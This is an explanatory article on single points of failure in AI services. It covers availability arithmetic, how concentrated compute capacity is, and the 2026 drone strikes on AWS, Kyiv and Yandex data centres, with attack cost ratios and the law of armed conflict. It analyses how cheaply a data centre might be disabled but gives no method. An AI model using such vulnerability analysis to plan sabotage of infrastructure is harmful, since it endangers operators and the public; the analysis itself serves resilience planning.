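# Single points of failure in AI infrastructure and cheap attacks on them

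## What does an AI service depend on, and what is a single point of failure?

A single point of failure is a component whose loss alone stops a whole service. The idea comes from reliability engineering and is older than AI, but it now matters for a handful of AI services because so many people use them. ChatGPT had 800 million users by January 2026, according to an OpenAI engineer's account of the database behind it (Zhang, 2026, *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users*).

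Those people use a deployment, which is a trained model together with everything that lets users reach it. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and its owner can run as many copies as there is hardware for. The rest of the deployment is harder to duplicate. It includes buildings, power feeds, network links, login systems and databases, and some of these may exist only once.

Such parts can fail by accident, or someone can break them on purpose. In March 2026, for example, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, as *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) recounts. Whether a failure interrupts the service depends on how the parts are connected. Users may notice nothing when a data centre goes down, yet a bad configuration change can lock all of them out without any physical damage.

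### The path of one request

Suppose someone types a question into a chat app on a phone. The phone needs the service's network address to send the question, so it sends the service's name to a name server, which looks up the address. If no reply arrives and the phone has no recent address stored, it can't send the question, even if all the service's machines are working.

Once the phone has the address, it opens an encrypted connection, often to a delivery network rather than to the AI company itself. A delivery network is a group of machines in many cities, usually owned by a specialist firm, that accepts connections close to users, filters out junk traffic and passes the rest on. To check the login, the service then has to look up in a database whose account this is, what the account has paid for and how much of its allowance is left.

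Databases are hard to duplicate because two copies that both accept changes can end up with conflicting data. According to Zhang, OpenAI runs a PostgreSQL database on Microsoft's Azure cloud in which one primary server handles every write, and nearly 50 read-only replicas are spread across several parts of the world. Zhang calls the primary server "a single point of failure". Engineers moved most reads to the replicas so that the most critical requests still work when the primary is down, and they keep a hot standby, a continuously synchronised copy that can take over. Zhang reports 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of outage a year, but does not explain how OpenAI measured it. He also reports one incident of the highest severity in twelve months, which occurred when an image generator brought in more than 100 million new users within a week.

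After login, the request reaches the machines that run the model. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes this stage for one Microsoft platform. A gateway receives the request. A load balancer checks the health and free capacity of the machines behind it, groups requests into batches and schedules them. An inference engine then runs the model on a cluster of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs. (Inference is running a trained model to answer requests.) The weights of a large model do not fit into one chip's memory, so each working copy usually spans several accelerators and fails if any of them does.

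The model may need to search the web, look up a company's documents or run code. Another service, perhaps run by another firm, does this, and the result goes into the model's input. The answer then streams back to the phone along the same route as the question.

AWS's *Availability*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, separates hard dependencies, whose interruption directly interrupts the service, from soft ones, whose failure the application can make up for. Web search is usually a soft dependency, since the model can still answer without it, though less well. Login is a hard dependency unless the company lets people use the service without signing in.

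Ranganathan and colleagues reviewed 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine and about 20% in the infrastructure under it. Few of the faults on this path spread widely, as about 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint, meaning one address at which the platform serves a model. However, all 156 incidents were of severity 2 or 2.5 on a scale where 0 is the worst. An outage of the whole platform would presumably be rated more severe, so the 96% figure is weak evidence about rare, platform-wide failures.

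### What lies underneath

Every stop on the route is software running on machines in a building. The machines need electricity and cooling. Clancy and Naugle put the power draw of a rack of AI servers at 30 to 100 kilowatts, and in some cases 250, with liquid cooling required above about 100 kilowatts. The building also needs network links to the outside world, people who can diagnose a fault at any hour, and spare parts for repairs.

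The loss of some of these needs stops a service faster than the loss of others. A machine that loses grid power stops as soon as the backup batteries and generators give out. A densely packed hall can run for only minutes without cooling. If technicians or spare parts become unavailable, little changes on the first day, but capacity shrinks week by week as broken machines go unrepaired.

Components can also share physical dependencies that a software diagram doesn't show. Two gateways that look independent to a programmer may sit in the same room, on the same power feed.

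### The arithmetic of series and parallel

Availability is the share of time in which a service works. AWS lists how much outage the usual targets allow per year: 3 days 15 hours at 99%, 8 hours 45 minutes at 99.9%, and 52 minutes at 99.99%. Availability depends on how long repairs take as well as how often parts fail. AWS estimates it as the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to recover. A part that fails every 150 days and takes an hour to restore is available 99.97% of the time. If the repair takes a day instead, availability drops to 99.3%.

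When a request needs every one of several components, they are in series and their availabilities multiply. Take five components at 99.9% each:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995

That is 99.5% availability, or about 44 hours of outage a year, even though each part is down for less than nine hours. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article on Google's practice, has the subtitle "You're only as available as the sum of your dependencies." The warning is correct, although strictly the outages are what add up, and only approximately.

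Redundancy means having more of a component than the service needs, and failover means moving the work to the spare when the first one fails. If a second, independent site at 99.5% availability backs up the first, the service stops only when both are down at once. The chance of that is 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or about 13 minutes of downtime a year. *Exponential Value at Linear Cost* (Brooker, 2023) gives the general rule that N independent copies, each with availability A and able to carry the full load alone, give the system an availability of 1 − (1 − A)^N. Each extra copy costs about the same as the last and cuts the remaining downtime by the same large factor.

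Brooker, an engineer at AWS, then adds that if all the copies depend on one shared component with availability D, the whole expression is multiplied by D, which lowers the result. His example is a data centre, but the formula applies equally well to a login system. If both sites depend on a login system with 99.9% availability, the overall availability is 0.999 × 0.999975 ≈ 0.99898, or about nine hours of downtime a year.

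| Arrangement | Availability | Outage per year |
|---|---|---|
| One site, five components in series at 99.9% each | 99.5% | about 44 hours |
| Two independent sites at 99.5% each | 99.9975% | about 13 minutes |
| The same two sites behind one login system at 99.9% | 99.9% | about 9 hours |

A third site would now win back only those 13 minutes. The login system is the single point of failure, and money spent anywhere else is close to wasted. (Risk analysts extend the idea to minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of components whose joint loss stops the service; a single point of failure is a cut set of one.)

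The 13 minutes in the second row is too optimistic for any real pair of sites, because it assumes that failover is instant and faultless and that each site has room for the other's users. Two equal sites can cover for each other only if each normally runs at no more than half capacity; with five equal sites, each can run at 80%. Idle accelerators are expensive, and at least one large developer has few. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says in its share prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If a company in that position lost a big site, it would probably stay online but have to ration its service, with slower answers and tighter limits.

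### When the spares fail together

The most damaging mistake is to assume wrongly that components will fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several such components at once. Cloud providers sell a partial remedy by letting customers run their work in separate locations. A region is a provider's geographic cluster of data centres, and an availability zone is one of the separately powered groups of data centres within it. AWS advises customers to spread their work over several zones, so that if one fails, the others keep running.

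Zones protect against a fire or a failed power feed, but less against a fault that spreads through software. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI rolled out a new monitoring service across its fleet and overwhelmed its control planes, the software that starts, configures and directs the machines that do the work. OpenAI's post-mortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, reports that all its services were down or severely degraded from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. According to the passages in Willison (2024), *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, OpenAI ran hundreds of clusters around the world, and the new service made every machine in each cluster send resource-intensive operations to that cluster's control plane. The control planes failed in most of the large clusters. Having hundreds of clusters did not prevent the outage, because the same change reached them all. The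 outage lasted 4 hours 22 minutes, about as much downtime as a 99.95% availability target allows in a year.

An AI service depends on its control plane, which is easy to overlook because user requests do not normally pass through it.

### Why training stalls where inference carries on

Each copy of a deployed model handles its own users' requests without depending on the other copies. If one stops working, the requests it was handling fail, and the load balancer sends new ones to the other copies.

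Synchronous training, a standard way to train a large model, has no such slack. Thousands of accelerators work on one set of weights. Each processes its share of a batch of data and computes how the weights should change. They then exchange and average their results, and the next step begins only when the average is complete. One dead chip or slow network link keeps all the others waiting. The operators then have to remove the faulty machine, reload the last saved state of the model (a checkpoint) and repeat the work done since.

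If 1,000 servers, each available 99.9% of the time, serve users separately, the operator loses on average one thousandth of its capacity. If they form a single synchronous run with no spares, the series formula shows that all of them are up at once only 0.999^1000 of the time, or about 37%. Real runs do better because operators hold machines in reserve and save checkpoints often, but the burden of handling failures still grows with the size of the run.

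Training and inference also differ in where they run. Clancy and Naugle describe training as long, intensive computation, typically in dedicated facilities with specialised hardware, and inference as a more variable load on a mixture of hardware. Losing a giant site could therefore hurt a developer's next model more than the one its customers are using, since a stalled training run doesn't interrupt their service.

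In principle, a developer that lost a site could stop its research and use those accelerators to serve users, which would considerably reduce the rationing. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, with most of the rest going to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says it runs its computing capacity as one shared resource, but how fast it could make this switch is not public.

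### How concentrated the capacity is

The best outside figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest site Epoch AI tracks as of November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI expects 2,263 megawatts at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and 1,925 at New Carlisle in 2028. It also finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

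These numbers are rough. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that means a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site, even if they don't share a network, so a fire in one building may not affect the others.

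No single site seems critical to the world's total AI computing capacity. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that all the sites in its dataset together held about 26% of that capacity at the end of March 2026, so any one of them held much less. Losing the largest would be disastrous for its users but would reduce the industry's capacity only modestly. Concentration is a greater concern for a single developer, which may have a large part of its capacity in a few places and under a few contracts.

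For one developer the contracts are partly visible, thanks to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus that the company filed on 26 October. Tom's Hardware extracted these commitments from it:

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, on lease | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases |
| SpaceXAI (a SpaceX subsidiary) | Nvidia GPUs | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 |
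| Google | Google TPUs | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | expected to exceed $20 billion | first capacity in 2027 |

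The eight suppliers and four families of chip provide less redundancy than they appear to, because roughly half of the money goes to hardware of one design, Google's, when the total includes the further $125 to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on TPU capacity from 2028. This share is approximate because the sums mix minimums, caps and estimates.

Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns work to different chips and clouds. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this reduces the company's dependence on any one supplier. But the same prospectus warns that moving workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Both can be true, because software can route some of today's requests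 to another cloud, but replacing a cloud permanently requires equivalent hardware that nobody else has booked. All the work may also depend on the orchestration layer itself, and Brooker's D applies to it as it does to any login system.

People can reach Claude in more ways than they can reach most websites. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy access through their existing cloud accounts, and Hindustan Times reports that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic's own login failed, some of those customers might still have access.

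Developers also share sites with their rivals. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, and SpaceX trains its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. A single event there would affect both companies. Anthropic could also lose the capacity if SpaceX cancels, which Tom's Hardware notes either side can do on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

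OpenAI's infrastructure is harder to assess because the company has filed its own prospectus confidentially. Zhang's post shows that OpenAI's primary database runs on Azure. Quartz (2026) reports that Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank, has about seven gigawatts of planned capacity. Neither fact shows how OpenAI divides its live traffic among providers.

The details that matter most for availability do not seem to be public for any of these companies: which sites hold serving copies of a given model, how much spare capacity each site has, and which login, database and control systems the sites share. Anthropic also does not disclose its capacity by chip or in gigawatts. An outsider therefore cannot fill in the table of availabilities for a real service, even though they can add up megawatts and dollars.

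Even the list of suppliers is incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November with its partners' filings during the year and counted 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. The prospectus does not mention Akamai, best known for its delivery network, though Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it and Akamai names Anthropic in its own filings.

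## How cheaply can a data centre be put out of action, and for how long?

The best-known estimate comes from Gladstone AI, an American firm that studies the national-security risks of AI. Its *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) claims that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. Nobody has publicly tested the claim. But Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026, and the aftermath gives a much better idea of how long recovery takes than of what the attacks cost.

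### Where the $30,000 comes from

In November 2024, Jeremie and Edouard Harris toured a data centre that housed AI machines for a large cloud company. With them were former special forces operators and intelligence professionals, who looked at the building as an attacker would. One operator with front-line experience thought a strike could destroy a key component "for under 20k". Asked how long it would take to get back online afterwards, the site's security lead replied, "A year? Six months at least." The upper figure of $30,000 comes from a footnote about an attack described only in redacted form.

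Both the cost and the duration are therefore spoken estimates from unnamed people. Harris and Harris responsibly redacted the method and the component, but this means outsiders can't check the cost. They also redacted most of the security lead's answer, so it is unclear whether he meant that the whole building would be shut down for six months or that repairs would take six months while part of it kept running. The operator also said that his estimate applied only if the attacker already had the necessary parts. Harris and Harris argue throughout the report that American AI is badly protected, so they had a reason to pick out the most alarming claim they heard.

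The estimated recovery time is more believable than the estimated cost of the attack, because a security lead ought to know how long his suppliers take. Harris and Harris write that many critical components are on multi-year back-order, although special government powers could shorten the wait considerably. The cost estimate is less reliable because, according to one of the operators, simple and cheap additions to the building would stop the lowest-cost versions of the attack. If so, the estimate applies to an unprotected site in 2024, and owners who read the report may have added the protection since.

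### From a price to a cost ratio

The cost ratio is the damage an attack does divided by what the attack cost. Suppose the $2 billion facility has a useful life of five years. Each year of use is then worth $400 million, so six idle months waste $200 million. Dividing that by the attack's $30,000 cost gives a ratio of about 6,700.

The $200 million figure is rough. It leaves out repair costs and customers' losses. It is too high if part of the building keeps running or the owner can move the chips elsewhere.

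A larger problem is that the calculation assumes the attack works. If only one attempt in a hundred does, the attacker spends 100 × $30,000 = $3 million for each success, and the ratio falls to about 67. If the attacker also spends a single $10 million on preparation for all hundred attempts, each success costs $13 million and the ratio falls to about 15.

Assuming that preparation can be reused favours the attacker, because a failed attempt may expose the people involved or prompt the owner to put up a fence. If every attempt needed its own $10 million, a success would cost about $1 billion, five times the damage it did.

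| Assumption | Cost per success | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt works | $30,000 | about 6,700 |
| One attempt in 100 works | $3 million | about 67 |
| The same, with $10 million of preparation that serves all 100 attempts | $13 million | about 15 |
| The same, with $10 million of preparation for each attempt | about $1 billion | about 0.2 |

Nobody has measured the one-in-a-hundred chance or the $10 million, which are both illustrative. But they affect the result far more than the price of the weapon, which is only 0.3% of the cost in the last row.

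Most of what the headline figure omits is probably preparation. The attacker has to find out which component matters and whether the owner keeps a spare, and then get access, which may mean getting people or equipment across a border unnoticed. If the victim later works out who did it and retaliates, the attacker may lose something worth much more than $13 million. Harris and Harris think no site can be impenetrable, so they want security good enough that any successful attack can be traced, which would make the threat of retaliation credible.

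### The Gulf: two zones, then a region

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* identifies the drones as Shahed-type, which fly one way and explode on impact. Another drone came down near an AWS facility in Bahrain.

The drone strikes significantly impaired two of the three availability zones in the UAE region, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. The third kept running, though the strikes indirectly affected some of its services. Customers using the data centres in both countries had trouble with virtual servers, storage, databases and the console for managing them. AWS prioritised restoring storage and one of its databases because many other services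 depend on them. It told customers to back up their data immediately and to consider moving to another region.

The Iranian strikes damaged the structures of AWS facilities and cut the power, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires also damaged equipment, according to AWS, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Delo reports that people in the region had problems with bank payments and ride-hailing.

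The Bahrain region fared worse, though over several months. It lost one availability zone (AZ) in March, and AWS began advising customers to leave the region. Most had done so by April, when disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it had run out of ways to recover what remained. In the status update, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), AWS wrote that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Customers permanently lost any data they had kept only in the Bahrain region, or only in one particular zone of the UAE region.

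By then 198 days had passed since the first strikes. AWS was still replacing infrastructure in the UAE and working on the other two zones there. It promised news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. The security lead's guess of at least six months was therefore, if anything, optimistic for these sites. He was talking about a single strike on a site in peacetime, though, so the comparison isn't quite fair. In the Gulf, AWS had to decide whether to install expensive machines in places that Iran might hit again, and it had warned in March that operations could remain "unpredictable".

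Iran disabled buildings and impaired a cloud region in the UAE, while in Bahrain the region itself failed. The reported damage was local, so a company with a working copy of its service on another continent could carry on from there. An AI service that ran only in Bahrain would have gone offline in April, whereas one that also ran in Europe would have lost some capacity and perhaps become slower for users in the Gulf.

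It was unclear at first whether Iran meant to hit AWS, and Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) gave no view on this. Delo now calls the UAE strikes the first deliberate attack on a large data centre in a war. Even if they were deliberate, they may not have been the first, because a Russian missile destroyed a government backup data centre in Kyiv in February 2022, according to a chronology in RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* (2026).

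### Kyiv: damage with and without a backup

Russia attacked Ukraine's data centres again in September 2026, this time systematically. These sites carried internet traffic, television and ordinary business computing, and none of the reports mentions an AI service. They still allow a useful comparison because several operators in one city were hit within about two weeks, with very different results. The table combines RTVI's chronology with The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations* and Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

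| Operator affected | When | What happened to its services |
|---|---|---|
| BeMobile | start of the campaign | temporary failures; cloud tenants moved most services to backup sites |
| UTELS, an internet provider | 23 September | with other disruptions that day, about 100,000 households had internet trouble |
| MiroHost | 24 September | the strike destroyed the building; the company could give no date for a return |
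| Datagroup | 25 September | all services continued from backup sites, according to the company |
| Cosmonova | 25 and 26 September | the site closed for good; several television channels went off the air |

Comparing Datagroup with Cosmonova supports the conclusion that damage to a building need not interrupt the service at all if the operator can run it somewhere else. The backup sites may not explain the whole difference, though, because Cosmonova was hit twice, and the second hit put an already struggling site out of action.

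Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents an internet exchange in Ukraine, told The Kyiv Independent that many providers had no duplicate equipment or sites abroad to fall back on because these are expensive. He expected outages of a couple of hours and a slower, glitchier network, but did not expect Russia to be able to knock out the whole country's internet.

The strikes have continued. In November, Russia's defence ministry reported a drone attack on the server rooms of another operator, MKM Telecom, according to Kommersant's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине*. On the night of 2 December, Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro, but the extent of the damage was unclear, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026).

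### Yandex: three sites in four days

Ukraine's attack on Yandex in October 2026 is the closest anyone has come to disabling a major AI service by force. Yandex runs Russia's dominant search engine, a large cloud business and the AI assistant Alice, and it trains its own language models. Ukrainian drones hit three of its five large data centres between 8 and 11 October.

The first strike started a fire at the site in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, and shut the site down completely. Yandex said that its main consumer services carried on. Among its cloud customers, the Russian Railways website had problems and a state bus company near Moscow couldn't sell tickets online, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Yandex told customers in the affected zone to use its other zones. A day after the first strike, a second disabled several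 modules of a site in the Kaluga region.

The third strike, early on Sunday 11 October, shut down the data centre in Vladimir, and this time Yandex had too little capacity left to absorb the loss. Yandex said its cloud was in "emergency" mode and described the remaining resources as unstable, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). It advised customers to use any other recovery plan they had. The disruption reached users in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia. The pizza chain Dodo could not take orders even in its own restaurants, as UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reports.

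Alice was among the services that failed, along with search, maps, taxis and mail. Later that Sunday, Yandex said access to all of these was coming back, with some functions still missing, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). Yandex did not say how long Alice had been unavailable or for how many people. The first strike alone had not been enough to interrupt this AI service, which is used across a country, but three strikes were, and its recovery began within about a day.

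A person familiar with Yandex's systems had described roughly this pattern to The Bell, a Russian news outlet whose account UA.News repeats. The source said Yandex could tolerate losing one data centre, but losing two would be serious and losing three could threaten its core services. Five equal sites can run at 80% of capacity and still cover for the loss of one, but they can run at only 40% if they must cover for the loss of three. Yandex's sites are not equal and its real margins are not public, but few companies would have paid for that much spare capacity in peacetime.

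Full recovery took longer. On 30 October, Yandex announced that the key functions of all its services were working again, though engineers were still restoring the rest, according to *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026). By early December it had restored 99.99% of access to the files on Disk, its file-storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Yandex restored service without the three damaged buildings, and no date for their return seems to be public.

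Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex restored 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud and gave up on the other 2.84%. The equipment was too badly damaged, and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026). Yandex now switches backups on by default for every new virtual machine, though customers can turn them off. It has also opened a new availability zone at a separate location.

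Most of what AWS and Yandex lost existed in only one place. A company that serves an AI model can easily keep copies of the weights elsewhere. Users' conversations and accounts are harder to protect, because they change every second.

### Did Yandex lose its chips?

The sites at Sasovo and Vladimir housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 accelerators. Sanctions make the accelerators very hard for a Russian company to replace. Soon after the strikes, the Russian science outlet T-invariant reported that soot had got into the server racks and caused widespread short circuits. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), T-invariant estimated that cleaning the machines could take up to half a year and replacing the damaged accelerators would take years.

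Yandex denies the unconfirmed report that the chips were lost. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) reports that on 26 October the company said all three supercomputers had survived undamaged and that it had already moved them to new sites. It gave no date for switching them on. Yandex has an interest in playing down the damage, and nobody independent appears to have inspected the machines. A working machine in the next edition of the Top500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, would be better evidence than either account.

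Whether the chips survive matters for the cost ratio, because in an AI data centre they usually cost more than the building around them. If the owner can carry them out and plug them in elsewhere a month later, the $200 million of damage in the calculation above falls to about $33 million, plus the cost of the move and a new site. If soot and water have ruined them, the damage stays at $200 million or goes higher. A free hall with enough power and cooling is hard to find at short notice, and Yandex had help from Russia's digital ministry, which found reserve sites for Yandex's key systems.

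Even losing all the supercomputers might not have kept Alice offline, since Yandex used them mainly for training. Valery Stromov, who heads the Alice division, also described a system that automatically moves servers from answering users' questions to training in the evening, when fewer people are asking, and moves them back by day. In an emergency, an operator with such a system can keep all of those servers answering questions.

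The strikes had little effect on AI outside Russia. In *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin expected almost none because Russia is far from the frontier. He cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI, puts the gap at six to nine months. Martin, who wrote before Yandex's denial, expected the strikes to set Russian AI back further because of the A100s.

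### What the drones cost

Firepoint, a Ukrainian arms manufacturer, said its FP-1 one-way attack drones had hit the Kaluga site, according to IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia*. Firepoint did not say how many drones Ukraine had launched or what they cost. Iran has not disclosed the number or cost of its drones either. Published estimates for Shahed-type drones mostly fall between $20,000 and $50,000, so a single drone costs about as much as Gladstone's entire attack.

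A raid needs more than one drone, because air defences shoot many down and others miss. Suppose Ukraine sent 100 drones at $50,000 each against Sasovo, or $5 million in total. Yandex was worth about $16 billion in October, and its shares fell 3% after that strike, a loss of roughly $480 million in market value. That loss would be nearly 100 times the cost of the drones, or about 10 times if Ukraine had sent 1,000.

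These numbers are very rough. The fall in the share price also reflects investors' fear of further strikes, and may have had other causes. Ukraine may not have been aiming at the data centre, which shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant that has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* does not establish which was the target.

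Still, the rough ratio holds even if the number of drones is wrong by a factor of ten, and it seems safe to say that Ukraine's munitions cost less than the damage they did. But drones that can fly hundreds of kilometres and find a building depend on a wartime industry's factories, test ranges and intelligence services, which Ukraine had already paid for. Someone starting from nothing would have to build or hire these, and would be closer to the bottom of the table of cost ratios than to the top. The attacker in all of the 2026 cases was a state at war, so they are poor evidence that a small group could do the same on $30,000.

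The wars also show that a country that attacks data centres risks retaliation against its own. After the Sasovo strike, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, did not explicitly claim it, but said that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion" and pointed to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres. If retaliation was the motive, Russia's September campaign against Kyiv's data centres led to the strikes on three of Yandex's in October, and perhaps to those that followed. TechRadar counts about five data centres struck across Russia that month, belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and the social-media company VK.

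Much of the remaining cost falls on customers. Yandex amended its user agreement to exclude liability for drone attacks. It told the Russian outlet RBC that the law already provided for this and that it was only making its terms uniform. AWS stopped charging for services in the affected parts of the Gulf, according to Delo, but this does not restore lost data. Insurance against war damage in the Gulf has become more expensive. Some Russian companies have looked for hosting in Kazakhstan, and two industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that a few had already begun to move.

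### Stargate UAE

Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that would mainly serve AI. The cluster would cost $30 billion and is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other American partners. The first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026.

In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared that facilities in the Middle East linked to 18 American technology companies were "legitimate targets". The list included Oracle, Microsoft and Intel, according to ifeng's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map. In October, Iran's security chief again threatened data centres in the Gulf, and the subsea cables that serve them, if the fighting resumed. None of the reports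 describes a strike on Stargate UAE.

The threats seem to have changed the plans anyway. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The original plan put all five gigawatts on one campus of ten square miles, but four of the six expected a network of data centres across the country instead. Officials were also considering air defences and putting some facilities underground, with the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Construction of the first phase would continue with some changes (NDTV Profit, *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*).

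All of this comes from anonymous sources. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or what the changes would cost. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that it continuously reviewed the details for security and resilience. OpenAI spoke of "good progress" and did not address the redesign.

Splitting the campus into distant sites would limit the damage from one raid, though perhaps only modestly, because a drone damages part of one building and a ten-square-mile campus has a great many buildings. A single campus is vulnerable because its buildings share some systems and because several buildings can easily be hit on the same night. Five distant sites of one gigawatt each would need separate raids, and losing one would leave 80% of the capacity, but the same enemy could still reach all five. AWS's zones in Bahrain were also separate, and one war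 disabled two of them within two months. A working copy in a country that is not under attack would protect users better.

Dispersal also suits inference better than synchronous training, because long distances slow the constant exchange of results that training requires. If the UAE mainly wants to serve its government and businesses, it loses little by spreading out its data centres.

### When is a data centre a lawful target?

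The usual test for whether an object is a military objective is in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. An object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. Everything else is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it. Iran and the United States have signed the protocol without ratifying it, but lawyers widely regard the core of this definition as customary law, which binds both countries anyway.

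A data centre that handles targeting data for an army can therefore be a lawful target, even if a private company owns it and most of its customers are civilians. Russia's defence ministry claims a military use for nearly every site it hits. It said the Dnipro data centre gave Ukraine's forces the connections they needed to process intelligence and satellite images, a claim CNews repeats without independent evidence. If the claim is true, the site could well be a lawful target. But an attacker's assertion is not enough in law, and in case of doubt, an object that normally serves civilians counts as civilian.

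The test does not consider the owner's nationality, so a list of 18 American companies does not establish whether a particular building of theirs contributes to military action. Nor can a country justify an attack by saying that its own sites were hit first, because Article 52 also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would need to show that the Yandex sites served Russia's war effort. At Sasovo, it might argue that it was aiming at the machine-tool plant, whose owner says that defence companies use its equipment, and that the damage to the data centre was incidental.

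Even when the target is lawful, the attacker must take precautions to spare civilians, and must call the attack off if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. These rules are hard to apply to a cloud region, where one hall may hold both an army's files and a hospital's. Burnt buildings and injured staff clearly count as harm, but lawyers disagree about whether lost data counts as damage to an object, and about how much weight to give to a bank or an AI assistant being out of service for a week.

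These rules apply only in armed conflict. In peacetime, the kind of attack on an American data centre that Harris and Harris describe would be an ordinary crime if private individuals carried it out. If a state was behind it, it could also violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

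## Can a loss of power or cooling stop an AI service?

An ordinary electrical fault can cut the power to a data centre, just as drone strikes did in the Gulf. On 26 December 2024, a power failure in one cloud data centre disrupted ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and several other OpenAI products. From 10:40 a.m., more than 90% of requests to them failed, according to OpenAI. ChatGPT did not fully recover until 6:20 p.m.

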